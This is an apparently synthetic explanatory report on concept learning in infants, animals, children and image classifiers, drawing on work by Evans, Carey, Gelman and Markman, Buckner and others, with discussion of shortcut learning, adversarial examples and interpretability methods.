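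The two tasks differ in more than the thinking they require. Photographs show finer detail than models, and handling an object is more engaging than looking at a picture. Mandler admits that the exact reasons for the different results are unknown. Learning broad categories before narrow ones isn't a sure sign of concepts either. Mandler cites a study by Paul Quinn and Mark Johnson in which two-month-olds distinguished pictures of mammals from pictures of furniture, but not cats from other mammals. Quinn and Johnson suggest that all perceptual learning may start with broad divisions.

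Mandler has better evidence from the conclusions that babies draw. She and McDonough acted out simple events with models, such as giving an animal a drink, and watched which other models the babies used when they copied the event. The babies extended what one animal did to other animals, not just the ones that looked most like it. Mandler doubts that they were going by curved outlines or soft textures, because she sees no reason for a baby to assume that curved things drink and straight-edged things don't. A baby who expects any animal to drink is using the category to predict something she hasn't seen, which goes beyond telling animals from vehicles.

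### Three tests for a concept

Making one prediction about drinking is much less than the birdwatcher can do with her concept of a heron, and philosophers disagree about how much a thinker must be able to do to have a concept. Evans proposed that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. He called this the generality constraint. If the birdwatcher can think that the heron is asleep and that the farmer is angry, she can also think that the heron is angry, even if it has never occurred to her. On his view, thoughts have parts that a thinker can reuse in other thoughts. Evans made an exception for combinations that don't make sense, such as the thought that the number seven is asleep.

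Elisabeth Camp adds a requirement of stimulus independence, the ability to use a representation when the thing it represents isn't there. For example, the birdwatcher can lie in bed and wonder whether herons nest in winter. On Camp's view, a creature that can combine its representations freely, but only in response to what is in front of it, does not think with concepts.

Shea contrasts two kinds of step from one representation to another. The steps in a special-purpose system such as the farmer's sprinkler are reliable only because of what its representations stand for, since turning on the water makes sense for herons but would be pointless for ducks. Other steps work for any content. The birdwatcher can conclude that the heron took the frog from "The heron or the crane took the frog" and "It wasn't the crane", and the same reasoning would work for burglars. For Shea, conceptual thought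 can use both kinds of step.

Evans's constraint is about thoughts, so phonemes don't satisfy it. A speaker can silently rearrange the sounds of "bad" into "dab" when nobody is speaking, so her phonemes recombine and don't depend on a stimulus. But they combine into words, not thoughts, and neither the sound "b" nor its place in "dab" is true or false of anything in the world.

Shea's contrast also helps to describe what the babies learned from the cups. Before nine and a half months, babies who had learned to attend to red and green usually didn't notice a change from yellow to blue, but older babies were more likely to. The younger babies seem to have learned about two particular colours, while the older ones had begun to learn about colour in general. The babies' responses to colour don't show that they could satisfy the generality constraint, but neither do their responses to shape.

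### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that they had taught pigeons to sort photographs. A pigeon got food for pecking only when a slide showed a person. The people could be near or far away, alone or in groups, and were sometimes partly hidden. The birds also sorted slides they had never seen. In later experiments, Herrnstein and his colleagues taught pigeons to recognise trees, bodies of water and fish, which pigeons have little reason to know about.

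Herrnstein and Loveland described this ability as a concept, but it doesn't pass any of the three tests. The experiment gave the pigeon no way to combine "person" with anything else, and the pigeon used the category only when a slide was in front of it and only to guide its pecking. A model that stores examples and compares new slides with them could do as well. Pigeons could still have concepts, since they may have abilities that the experiment didn't test.

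In 1988, William Vaughan randomly divided 40 photographs of trees into two groups and rewarded pigeons for pecking at one group. He then repeatedly switched which group earned food. Eventually the birds needed to see only a few photographs after a switch before they changed their response to the rest. No common feature set the photographs in one group apart from those in the other, so the birds weren't relying on resemblance. They behaved as though they had concluded that a photograph would now earn food because it belonged with others that did.

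This goes beyond what the camera does, but it is still a single kind of conclusion, and a machine with two lists and a switch could produce it. The pigeons are more like the sprinkler than the birdwatcher, although their use of the category can change.

### Honeybees

Honeybees are harder to classify. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and dances, and the angle and duration of the dance indicate the direction and distance of the food. Bees dance about nectar, pollen and water, and when a colony is looking for a new home they also dance about nest sites. A bee that can represent nectar in one place and water in another can apparently also represent them with the locations swapped. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that bees have concepts. On his view, they have simple beliefs about where things are, which combine with their desires to determine where they fly.

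Bees probably don't satisfy the generality constraint as Evans stated it, which requires an animal to be able to combine everything it can represent in every way that makes sense. A bee can represent flowers by their colour and nest sites by their location, but there is no obvious reason to think it could represent a nest site as yellow. Carruthers replies that this version is too strict and that each concept need only be able to combine with some others, a weaker requirement that bees meet. A bee may never form some combinations simply because it has no use for them.

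It is less clear whether bees meet Camp's condition of stimulus independence. After following a dance inside a dark hive, a bee flies to flowers it can't yet see. The dance prompts the flight, not the flowers, but the dance is itself a stimulus. Bees also return without a dance to a known food source at the time of day when food is usually available, although an internal clock may prompt them. Bees meet Camp's condition if it requires only that the thing represented be absent, but these cases don't show that they meet it if it requires something like wondering where the flowers are without then flying to them.

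Shea's contrast counts against treating the bee's navigation as conceptual, because calculating a route from directions and distances works only for places. But bees can also learn a rule that is not tied to one kind of content. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter a maze past a coloured sign and then choose the path with the same colour. Bees trained only with colours could then match striped patterns, and bees trained with smells could match colours. This rule is still far more limited than the birdwatcher's reasoning, because a bee can use it only to match one thing to another.

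So, on the same evidence, a bee could have concepts under Carruthers's version of the generality constraint and lack them under Evans's. The choice of version also matters for machines. An engineer could put the heron camera on a drone that recorded which birds were at which ponds. The drone could represent any bird it recognised at any pond it had visited, and could fly back to a heron that was out of sight. Its representations would recombine at least as freely as the bee's. Carruthers could still deny that the drone had concepts, but only by appealing to something other than recombination, such as the bee's desires.

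## How do examples and inferences work together in learning?

Unlike the heron camera and the reader, most people learn both to recognise things and to reason about them, and each ability helps them acquire the other. A child who already recognises horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a single sentence. Knowing something about how animals live also changes what she notices when someone shows her a new animal.

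### Telling someone what a zebra is

A dictionary explains words with other words, so someone who understood none of them could look things up forever without learning what any of them meant. Harnad (1987), in *Category Induction and Representation*, argues that people avoid this problem by sorting things. A learner meets members and non-members of a category, finds out from feedback which are which, and learns to detect the features that separate them. She can then name the category without defining it, and use the name to describe things she has never met. In Harnad's later example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and should then recognise the first zebra she sees.

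The features a learner picks out depend on what she has had to tell apart. Harnad imagines a machine that only has to distinguish trees from animals. It could call anything with more than one leg an animal, but this rule would fail on a stork sleeping on one leg. He also describes a Russian mushroom picker who tells a certain toadstool from an edible mushroom by its spots. After emigrating to the United States, the picker finds that rain can wash the spots off a local toadstool, so relying on spots could kill him. Harnad concludes that categories are always approximations, good enough for the alternatives a person has met so far. Any description that uses their names will be approximate too. For example, if a child has learned that a zebra is a striped horse and has to revise "horse" after meeting a donkey, her idea of a zebra also changes.

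Descriptions also leave things out. Someone who knows only that a zebra is a horse with stripes doesn't know which way the stripes run. Similarly, a reader who knows only that a heron is "a tall grey bird with a long neck" can't use that description to tell a heron from a crane.

Harnad's account, like Brandom's, connects the reader's thoughts about herons to things she has seen, but Harnad says less about how she combines ideas. An engineer could program a camera to print "zebra" whenever its detectors for horses and stripes both responded. The learner needed only a sentence to combine the two, and she could have understood "a horse without a tail" just as well. That requires understanding "without", and it is hard to see how anyone could learn that word by sorting things.

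### From a look to a thought

In *Observational concepts*, Weiskopf describes two stages by which the ability to sort things gives a learner a symbol she can think with. She first builds a "perceptual analyser", a mechanism that groups things by their appearance. It may use stored views of an object, the scene around it, or the ways people handle it. She then notices the likeness that the analyser detects and coins a mental symbol for the kind of thing that looks like that. If the kind is herons, seeing one then makes the symbol available without any inference, but she can also use the symbol when no heron is in view.

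The camera has something like the analyser, which deals only with looks, but it doesn't have a symbol that can work independently of the analyser. On Weiskopf's view, that symbol is what allows a thinker to separate being a heron from looking like one. Because the symbol stands for things that have the look but aren't defined by it, the birdwatcher can wonder whether the heron in front of her is a decoy.

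Weiskopf calls the result an observational concept. Unlike a recognitional concept, it can survive losing its link to perception. His evidence comes from people with brain damage who can't identify objects by sight. One patient, C.K., could recognise objects only by touch, but he could describe them in detail and answer questions about how they looked. Another patient, ELM, played in a military brass band and could still describe the non-visual properties of brass instruments. These cases are strong evidence against the view that having a concept requires recognising the thing by sight. They are weaker evidence that a concept can survive without any link to perception, because C.K. still had his sense of touch.

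The account also offers a solution to a puzzle about how concepts develop. When the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to list the features of everyday objects, they mentioned that a chair has a seat and that you eat on a table. A child could hardly understand these features before she knew what chairs and tables were, so she can't have built the concepts out of them. Atomists take this to show that concepts have no parts. Weiskopf suggests that a concept can start as a bare symbol linked to how a thing looks and gain parts and inferences later, because the symbol helps the child keep track of tables and learn more about them.

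The hardest step to explain is how she coins the symbol. To introduce a symbol for the *kind of thing* that looks like that, she apparently has to be able to think of a kind as different from a look. Weiskopf attributes the change to the conceptual system's function of representing what things are, but he doesn't explain how a learner with only looks to go on would begin to do this.

### The shark and the tropical fish

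Keeping track of a kind is more useful to someone who expects its members to be alike in ways she can't see. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four-year-olds expect this. They showed each child 20 sets of three pictures. One set had a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark that looked like the dolphin. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish", said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water to breathe, and then asked how the shark breathes.

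The dolphin was the closer match in appearance. Adults had rated how alike the pairs looked on a scale from 1 to 7, and the similar-looking pairs averaged 5.49, while the pairs with the same name averaged 2.46. The children still gave the answer that matched the name 68 per cent of the time. More than a third of them did so consistently, and none consistently gave the answer that matched appearance. Undergraduates who answered harder questions about similar pictures based their answers on the category 86 per cent of the time.

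The researchers varied the task with other groups of children, most of them four years old. A child who guessed would score about 50 per cent.

| What the children had to decide | Answers that matched the category (%) |
|---|---|
| A hidden property, when name and looks conflicted | 68 |
| The same, after hearing that there were two good answers and they should pick the best | 73 |
| A hidden property, when name and looks agreed | 88 |
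| A hidden property, with no information about the other two pictures | 53 |
| A hidden property, when the matching pair had different names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny" | 63 |
| Which colour of dot to put on the picture | 57 |
| A property that depends on looks, such as weight | 49 |

The 20 children behind the 49 per cent figure responded in different ways. Four consistently went by looks, and twelve followed no clear pattern. The other four consistently went by category, even when this meant judging, for example, that a large pearl weighed as much as a small one. Some four-year-olds seem to have learned that categories matter before learning which properties they help predict.

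Gelman and Markman use the dots task to argue that children don't follow the category when it is irrelevant. The evidence is thin. The score for "rabbit" and "bunny" was reliably above chance and the score for the dots wasn't, but the two scores differ by only six points, with 16 children in each group. The individual patterns support the argument a little, since a quarter of the children with the dots went by looks more than half the time, compared with 6 per cent of the children who heard different names.

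The children also didn't have to work out the categories, because an adult told them what each thing was. In one of Frank Keil's studies, young children heard about an animal that looked exactly like a skunk but had a raccoon's heart and raccoon parents. They called it a skunk, and children didn't give more importance to what was inside until about second grade. A four-year-old may be able to draw conclusions from a category well before she can work out what belongs in it.

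### Is the name a premise or a feature?

The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky has a simpler explanation, in which the children never used the category. He says a young child treats a name as another feature of a thing, like its colour or shape. Two pictures with the same name therefore seem more alike to her, and she extends a property from one thing to whatever is most similar to it overall. She learns only later that members of a kind share hidden properties.

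An exemplar model shows how this could work. Let similarity fall off with distance as before, with c set to 1. Suppose that, by looks alone, the shark is 0.6 units closer to the dolphin than to the tropical fish, and that a difference in name adds 1.4 units of distance. If the experimenter calls the shark a fish, it is 0.8 units closer to the tropical fish, and the probability of choosing the tropical fish's way of breathing is 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁸), or 0.69. If she calls it a dolphin, it is 2 units closer to the dolphin, and the probability of choosing the dolphin's way is 0.88. The children scored 68 and 88 per cent. The model shows that a child could score 68 per cent without inferring anything from "It is a fish", but it isn't evidence for Sloutsky, because two adjustable numbers can match almost any two results.

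The other conditions are harder for him to explain. "Rabbit" and "bunny" are different names, so a shared name can't have made those pictures more alike. Anna Fisher and her colleagues later found that four-year-olds succeed mainly with pairs of words they hear together, as in "bunny rabbit", which suggests association rather than an understanding that the words mean the same thing. The questions about weight are a bigger problem, because the matching pictures still shared a name but the children no longer favoured them. A similarity model can accommodate this only if the name counts for less when the question is about weight, and the child then needs some way of knowing when to discount it.

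An experiment by Susan Carey, which Gelman and Markman describe, is also evidence that children don't rely on similarity alone. She showed children aged four to ten a mechanical monkey that banged cymbals. The children knew that real monkeys breathe, eat and have babies. Except for one group of four-year-olds, they denied that the mechanical monkey did any of these things, although it looked very much like a real one.

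Sloutsky's side also has experimental support. In *When Looks Are Everything*, he and his colleagues taught four- and five-year-olds to sort made-up creatures whose looks conflicted with their categories. The children learned the categories easily and used them for sorting, but ignored them when asked to extend a property from one creature to another. The Association for Psychological Science's *To children (but not adults) a rose by any other name* describes a study by Wei Deng and Sloutsky in which a creature's name sometimes suggested one category and its head another. Most adults relied on the name, while children relied on the head.

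Susan Gelman and Sandra Waxman replied that an arbitrary rule for sorting creatures gives a child no reason to expect the creatures to have anything else in common. That is a fair point, since adults don't expect people whose surnames start with M to have similar hearts. But it makes the view harder to test, because whenever children ignore a category, the view's defenders can say the children hadn't taken it for a real kind. The defenders need an independent way to tell whether a child takes a category for a real kind. For the moment, the children with the made-up creatures show that human learners can also sort by a category without inferring anything from it, at least for the length of an experiment.

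### Showing one thing to teach about many

Adults usually show children which examples matter. A parent might catch a baby's eye, say her name and point. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think babies are born ready to take such signals to mean that an adult is about to teach them something general. On their theory, called natural pedagogy, the baby takes what the adult then shows her about one object as information about the whole kind. She would then be treating the object as a sample of its kind, much as the naturalist's companions treat his plant.

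The best-known evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Jennifer Yoon, Mark Johnson and Csibra with nine-month-olds. An adult either greeted the baby and pointed at an object or just reached for it. A curtain then hid the object for a few seconds, and when it opened, either the object or its position had changed. Babies who had seen the pointing were more likely to notice a different object, while those who had seen the reaching were more likely to notice a different position. The theory predicts this, because an object's appearance helps identify its kind, but its position on a table doesn't.

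The result may not be reliable. Priya Silverstein and her colleagues failed twice to reproduce it, the second time after consulting one of the original researchers. Other critics suspect that eye contact just makes babies pay attention. Six-month-olds look where an adult is looking if she has first greeted them, but Joanna Szufnarowska and her colleagues found that they also do so if she has first shivered, which attracts their attention without teaching them anything.

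The evidence from older children is more convincing. Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman showed preschoolers that an object called a "blicket" could pick up paper clips, and then let them play with other blickets that couldn't. The children kept trying for longer if the adult had deliberately shown them than if she had seemed to do it by accident. Both groups had seen the same thing happen, so they differed in what they concluded about blickets in general. However, a preschooler could conclude that blickets generally pick up paper clips by thinking about why the adult had shown her, without being born with any expectation about teaching.

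### Knowing what to look for

Prior knowledge also affects what a person learns from an example. Rips, Smith and Medin (2012), in *Concepts and Categories*, point out that someone who classifies a metal cylinder as a flashlight can predict that it has batteries and a switch. If the flashlight also has an emergency siren, she may learn that flashlights can have sirens and wonder whether phones could have them too.

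In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the stronger claim that similarity can't explain why we group things as we do, because any two things have endlessly many features in common. A plum and a lawnmower are both found on Earth, and both weigh less than a hundred tonnes. We ignore such features because of our background theories, by which Murphy and Medin meant any body of explanatory knowledge, however rough. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully clothed, we conclude that he is drunk. Few of us have stored "jumps into pools in clothes" as a feature of drunk people, and he may not resemble any drunk person we remember. We classify him as drunk because that would explain what he did.

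An exemplar model could include some of this knowledge in the weights it gives to features. Harnad's mushroom picker could learn by trial and error to give spots less weight, but a mistake could kill him. A picker who knows that rain washes off this toadstool's spots can infer, without first making that mistake, that she should give spots less weight on a wet day. She can apply the same reasoning to any other marking that rain might remove.

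Rips tested whether people always put an object in the category it most resembles. He asked them to imagine a round object about three inches across, midway between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. They said it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. Pizzas can be almost any size, whereas the government makes every quarter the same size. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman later found that people chose the less similar category mainly when they had to explain their thinking aloud, so knowledge may override similarity less often in everyday life than Rips's result suggests.

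### Learning the words before the numbers

In the examples so far, background knowledge has helped people interpret things they could already represent. Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that learning how words relate to one another can also help children acquire concepts they couldn't have had before. She calls this bootstrapping, and her main example is how children learn to count.

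According to Carey, babies start with two ways of representing quantity, neither of which can represent exactly seven. They can keep track of up to three or four objects at once, and they can estimate the size of a larger collection well enough to distinguish eight dots from sixteen. A two-year-old then learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five", much as she might learn a nursery rhyme. At this stage all she knows about "five" is that it comes after "four". Carey calls such words placeholders because children learn their place in a structure, such as the counting list, before they learn what the words mean.

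The psychologist Karen Wynn checked what children understand about number words by asking them for a certain number of toys. At first a child will hand over one toy for "one" and a handful for any other number. Some months later she gets "two" right but still grabs a handful for "three", and after several more months she learns "three". She may be able to recite the numbers up to ten throughout this time.

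Usually between the ages of three and a half and four, a child starts using counting to give the right number of toys for any word she can count to. Carey's explanation is that she has noticed a parallel between the order of the number words, which she already knew, and the sizes of sets. The word "two" comes after "one", and a set of two has one more object than a set of one. The same is true of "three" and "two". She concludes that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before it, and this gives her a meaning for "seven", even though she could never have picked out a set of seven by looking.

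Lance Rips and other critics reply that the first few numbers don't support such a general conclusion. They fit equally well with a list that starts again after ten, so that "one" stands for both one and eleven. This is Goodman's grue problem again, and a child who settles on the ordinary numbers must already have some reason to prefer them. Fodor made the related objection that a child can't form the hypothesis that each word means one more than the last unless she can already think about one more, in which case she hasn't gained a new kind of concept.

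Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found evidence that the insight comes more slowly than Carey suggests. They tested children who could already count out the right number of toys, asking, for example, whether a box of five toys would hold six or seven after one more was added. Many didn't know. They had learned a procedure for using number words but apparently hadn't yet drawn the general conclusion that was supposed to explain how they learned it. They could still use the order of a list to find out how many toys to hand over, so relations among words were guiding how they applied those words to things.

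### How could anyone learn a new concept?

Fodor's objection to Carey comes from a general argument. If learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about it, the learner must be able to think the hypothesis before testing it, so she must already have every concept the hypothesis uses. Fodor concluded from this that a great many concepts are innate.

Block's answer was that learners form hypotheses about a word's role in reasoning, not about its definition. When he studied physics, he met "force", "mass" and "energy" at about the same time, and nobody defined them in words he already knew. He learned how they were related and how to get the right numbers. But Block also shared Quine's doubts about separating the inferences that belong to a concept from the rest, and he suspected that a concept's whole inferential role contributes to its content. Sarnecki (2012), in *Weaving a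 Web*, argues that this view of content conflicts with Block's account of learning.

Suppose a girl who has the concepts BIRD, FISH and POND forms the hypothesis that a heron is a bird that takes fish from ponds. She watches what people call herons, finds that she was right, and acquires the concept HERON. She can now infer "It may be a heron" from "There is a bird standing in the pond", so the inferential roles of BIRD, FISH and POND have changed. If a concept is its whole inferential role, she tested her hypothesis with concepts she no longer has, and she can no longer state it. Her evidence supported the old hypothesis, and it is unclear why it should justify the way she uses HERON now.

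Learning several words at once doesn't avoid the problem. To learn how force is related to mass, Block had to use other concepts, and on his own view the new concepts would change those too. The philosopher Michael Dummett similarly worried that if the meaning of each word depended on all the others, nobody could learn a language one piece at a time.

Sarnecki thinks that Block can rescue most of his account by allowing that the changes are usually small. An adult's concept of a bird changes little when she learns about herons. Small systems are less stable. A fifth word might change a great deal for Wittgenstein's imagined builders, whose whole language consists of "slab", "beam", "block" and "pillar". Sarnecki calls the resulting process pseudo-rational because it looks and usually works like learning from evidence, though the evidence never quite supports the concept the learner ends up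 with. He also sees an advantage in this view, since it would explain why people who have mastered a concept are notoriously bad at defining it. Learning the concept would have changed the other concepts they need for the definition.

This reply requires a way to measure how similar two roles are, which Sarnecki admits nobody has. But his original argument may also rule out learning ordinary facts from evidence, which people obviously do. If a concept is its whole role, then finding out that herons nest in trees changes the concepts HERON and TREE, and the evidence for that belief would be disconnected from it in the same way. Either such small changes don't prevent learning from evidence, in which case they shouldn't prevent people from learning new concepts either, or a concept isn't its whole role.

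The learner might also get her first concepts by attaching symbols to perceptual analysers. On Weiskopf's account, she tests no hypothesis when she does this, so she needs no earlier concepts to state one. But this wouldn't explain how she learned about force and mass, which have no characteristic look.

Brandom's reply to the holism objection also avoids this difficulty. The word "heron" already has a role among the people around the girl, and she gradually learns to follow that role without changing it. Block can't use this answer, because he needs the role to explain what she herself does.

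## Do image classifiers do more than sort?

The heron camera is an invented example of an image classifier, a program that learns from labelled photographs and then gives each new photograph one label from a fixed list.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record how much red, green and blue light is at each point. In a convolutional network, a widely used design for image classifiers, the first layer slides a small grid of weights across the photograph. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results. Suppose a three-by-three grid has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On a patch with a brightness of 2 in the left column and 9 in the right, the sum is 3 × (9 − 2) = 21. On an evenly lit patch, it is 0. This grid detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and light on the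 right.

Each layer has many such grids, and each produces a map of where its feature occurs. A step called pooling then shrinks the maps, often by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so moving an edge by a pixel makes little difference. Later layers slide their own grids over these maps and can respond to combinations of edges, such as the outline of a bill. The last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the features. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 4 for "heron", 2 for "crane" and 0 for "gull" give "heron" a probability of 0.87.

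The weights usually start out random, and the training program repeatedly shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the labelled photographs. Researchers often use ImageNet, a collection with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* points out that sorting unseen photographs into such categories is almost the same task that psychologists have set for animals such as pigeons.

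The labelled photographs are the classifier's only source of information about herons. Inside the program, "heron" is a position in a list. If someone swapped the words "heron" and "teapot" in that list, the calculations would stay the same. This makes the classifier the closest artificial case of an ostensive representation. Augello, Gaglio and colleagues (2018), in *Concepts, Proto-Concepts, and Shades of Reasoning in Neural Networks*, use "proto-concept" for a category that rests only on similarity to examples. They argue that a network can sort by proto-concepts without understanding or representing anything. But by "representing" they mean something like seeing a drawing *as* a cube, and a state can stand for something without that.

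### Locke's triangle

Unlike an exemplar model, a trained network doesn't keep its examples. It has to get from particular photographs to something general, and philosophers have long struggled to explain how anything could do that. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle can't be equilateral or scalene but must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this. He and David Hume held that we reason about triangles by letting a particular one stand for the rest, but then we need some way to tell which of its features to ignore.

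Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that convolutional networks show how abstraction can work. Pictures of a heron in flight and a heron standing in reeds may share almost no pixels. Each layer transforms the image into a new format in which differences of position, angle and lighting matter less, until the representations of the two herons are close together. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. It doesn't require a picture of a heron in no particular posture. Similarly, a geometer can find what triangles share by checking which properties stay the same when she rotates or stretches them.

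This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a classifier only memorises photographs. Buckner limits his claim to categories that belong to a single system, and leaves aside concepts in a stricter sense that requires shared, objective standards of correctness. The labels also determine what the network learns to ignore. If they distinguished herons facing left from herons facing right, the network would no longer learn to ignore direction. So the network can abstract well from its examples and still learn a category other than herons.

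### Wolves, snow and missing objects

In a 2016 demonstration by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, which Freiesleben (2023) describes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The classifier gave the right label as long as wolves appeared in snow, but it is hard to argue that its state represented wolves.

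Newer systems can have the same problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on pictures that lacked an object but still had the surroundings or cues that usually go with it. The model wrongly reported the object in 56 to 65 per cent of cases. Further training against these associations reduced the rate to between 12 and 23 per cent. The baseline model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, is small, so the figures may not hold for the largest current models.

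People use backgrounds too. A birdwatcher expects herons near water, so she may be quicker to think a grey shape is a heron if it is in the reeds than if it is on a roof. But if she looks again and finds only reeds, she changes her mind.

More labels of the same sort won't remove a shortcut. If every photograph of a wolf has snow in it, the labels don't indicate that the snow is irrelevant. *MVI-Bench* (2025) notes that shortcuts are hard to reduce when training supplies answers without reasons. An engineer can add photographs of wolves on grass or mask the backgrounds, but she is again relying on her own concept of a wolf.

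### Small black dogs

Stuart Armstrong describes a more general version of the problem in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* Suppose the only dogs a learner has seen are small and black, and nothing else around her is. "Small and black" then picks out the dogs perfectly. Armstrong calls this a distinction rather than a definition. If she moves somewhere with white poodles and black rocks, the rocks will count as dogs by this distinction and the poodles won't. He thinks neural networks typically fail this way in unfamiliar surroundings.

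Armstrong contrasts distinctions with ostensive definitions, which he thinks people extend correctly from the small black dogs to the poodles. But the learner doesn't rely on examples alone. She also applies to dogs what she already knows about animals, including that they move and last through time. So his ostensive definitions are closer to what this report calls conceptual representations, while the camera has what he calls a distinction.

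Even the better kind of extension can go wrong. Suppose the learner next meets wolves and Saint Bernards, decides that both are dogs, and treats the enlarged group as her new standard. When she later meets every kind of dog and wolf, she may end up with a category of dog-wolves. If she had met them all at once, she might have formed the ordinary category of dogs. Armstrong also assumes there is one natural way to extend a set of examples, though he admits there could be several. This is the qua problem again, since the examples don't determine how wide the kind is.

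*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) compared several models small enough to run on automatic wildlife cameras. All of them were substantially less accurate on wildlife-camera images than on clean photographs. This fits Armstrong's account, but dark or blurred pictures are harder for anyone to identify, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the models had learned the wrong features.

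The mistakes are more informative. Accuracy was only 37 to 44 per cent for species but 77 to 80 per cent for orders, the much broader groups they belong to. The models identified mule deer correctly only 3.1 per cent of the time because they confused them with a close relative. An ornithologist would recognise that kind of mistake from herons and egrets. The models also did badly on aardvarks, at 17.1 per cent, but the wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. Few animals look like an aardvark, so resemblance doesn't explain those errors.

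### The panda and the gibbon

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a classifier correctly labelled "panda" and added noise too faint for people to notice. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon".

A change this small can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose a simplified classifier compares "gibbon" with "panda" by a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes each number by 0.01 in whichever direction favours "gibbon", each change shifts the sum by only 0.0001, but together they shift it by about 15. If "panda" was ahead by 10, "gibbon" is now ahead by 5, and the classifier is more than 99 per cent confident of the wrong answer.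 Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.04. A real network is more complicated than this sum, but it can behave similarly when the changes are small.

Mistaking a panda for a gibbon may not show that the classifier never represented pandas. As Freiesleben explains, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues concluded in 2019 that networks learn some features that people don't use, such as fine textures, which reliably go with a category in ordinary photographs. If so, the noise may work by adding real signs of a gibbon that people can't see. The classifier is then in much the same position as a birdwatcher fooled by a plastic heron.

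Freiesleben still sees a failure here, because the animal's shape should have outweighed a gibbon-like texture. This is a stronger criticism than saying that noise fooled the classifier, since a person who sees one animal's fur on another's body knows to go by the body. The failure also differs from the problem with the wolves, because the texture of a gibbon's fur belongs to gibbons, whereas snow isn't part of a wolf. A classifier that uses such textures may be tracking the kind, even if it weighs the evidence badly.

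### Does anything follow from "fur"?

The label has no inferential role in an ordinary classifier, because the calculation ends with it. The internal features are more likely to have one. According to a familiar account, early layers respond to colours and textures, later ones to parts such as ears or fur, and the last to whole animals. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, examines whether this account is true. He takes having a concept to be an ability that includes some inferential relations, such as that between being a cat and having fur.

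He finds evidence that networks can represent such relations, because they learn features that several categories share. For example, a network trained to recognise scenes developed a detector for aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not one of its labels. The detector helped it recognise both airfields and hangars.

Unlike the camera's label, the aeroplane state can combine with a state for a roof to support "hangar", or with one for open ground to support "airfield", when either state alone might not be enough. The two states are then a little like two premises for a conclusion. But the network can use the aeroplane state only through the connections it acquired in training, and in a standard classifier these run only from input to label. A person who hears that a building is a hangar expects to find aeroplanes inside, but such a network can't go from "hangar" to "aeroplane", and it can't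 suppose that there is an aeroplane when the picture doesn't show one.

Researchers also have trouble telling whether a state means "aeroplane". One method, network dissection, compares the part of an image that activates a unit with regions that people have labelled. It can find only concepts that people have labelled, so the best match may still be wrong. Räz points out that a region that contains a plane also contains a tube with wings. A second method generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, but the results can be ambiguous, and some units respond to a mixture of cats and cars.

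A third method, testing with concept activation vectors, starts with examples that a researcher chooses. The method finds a direction in the network's internal space that separates those examples from random images, then measures how much that direction affects a label. It has shown, for instance, that a network relies on red to identify fire engines. But if basketballs are the only orange things in the images, a direction meant to represent basketballs may represent orange instead. The researcher faces the learner's original difficulty, since she is trying to fix a meaning by giving examples. Räz recommends applying several methods to the same network, because agreement between them would be some evidence that they found the right concept.

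### One unit, one concept?

These methods encouraged the idea that each concept has its own unit in the network. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. That part must become active when the network processes instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must take away or change what the concept contributes to the output.

He argues that single units rarely meet the first condition well. Network dissection scores a unit by taking the area where its activity overlaps with the labelled object and dividing it by the total area that either covers. Two regions of 26 squares each that share 2 squares would score 2/50, or 4 per cent, which is the threshold the method's inventors used for a match. Even the best examples they displayed scored at most 30 per cent. In one network, up to 37 different units matched "aeroplane".

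The second condition matters more for whether a state has an inferential role. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant category by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably make little difference. That doesn't follow, because if many units serve the same function, removing one may have little effect because the others remain. His evidence counts against the idea that each concept has one unit but, as he accepts, a concept could still be spread across many.

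There is some evidence that networks learn generally useful features. Engineers often adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would hardly work if it had learned only incidental features of the first set of photographs. The philosopher Florian Boge takes a middle view, that a network develops proxies, which play the inferential role of a concept in certain contexts but don't capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts.

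### Testing networks against Fodor

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned some of Jerry Fodor's requirements for concepts into tests and applied them to five networks. One had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and two came from CLIP, a system trained on images with captions. The other two started with random weights and learned only from the experiment's own pictures.

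The pictures belonged to 18 invented categories with names such as "dax". Each category combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and either clean or fuzzy edges. A dax, for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Because every category had known parts, the researchers could check whether the network's states had corresponding parts.
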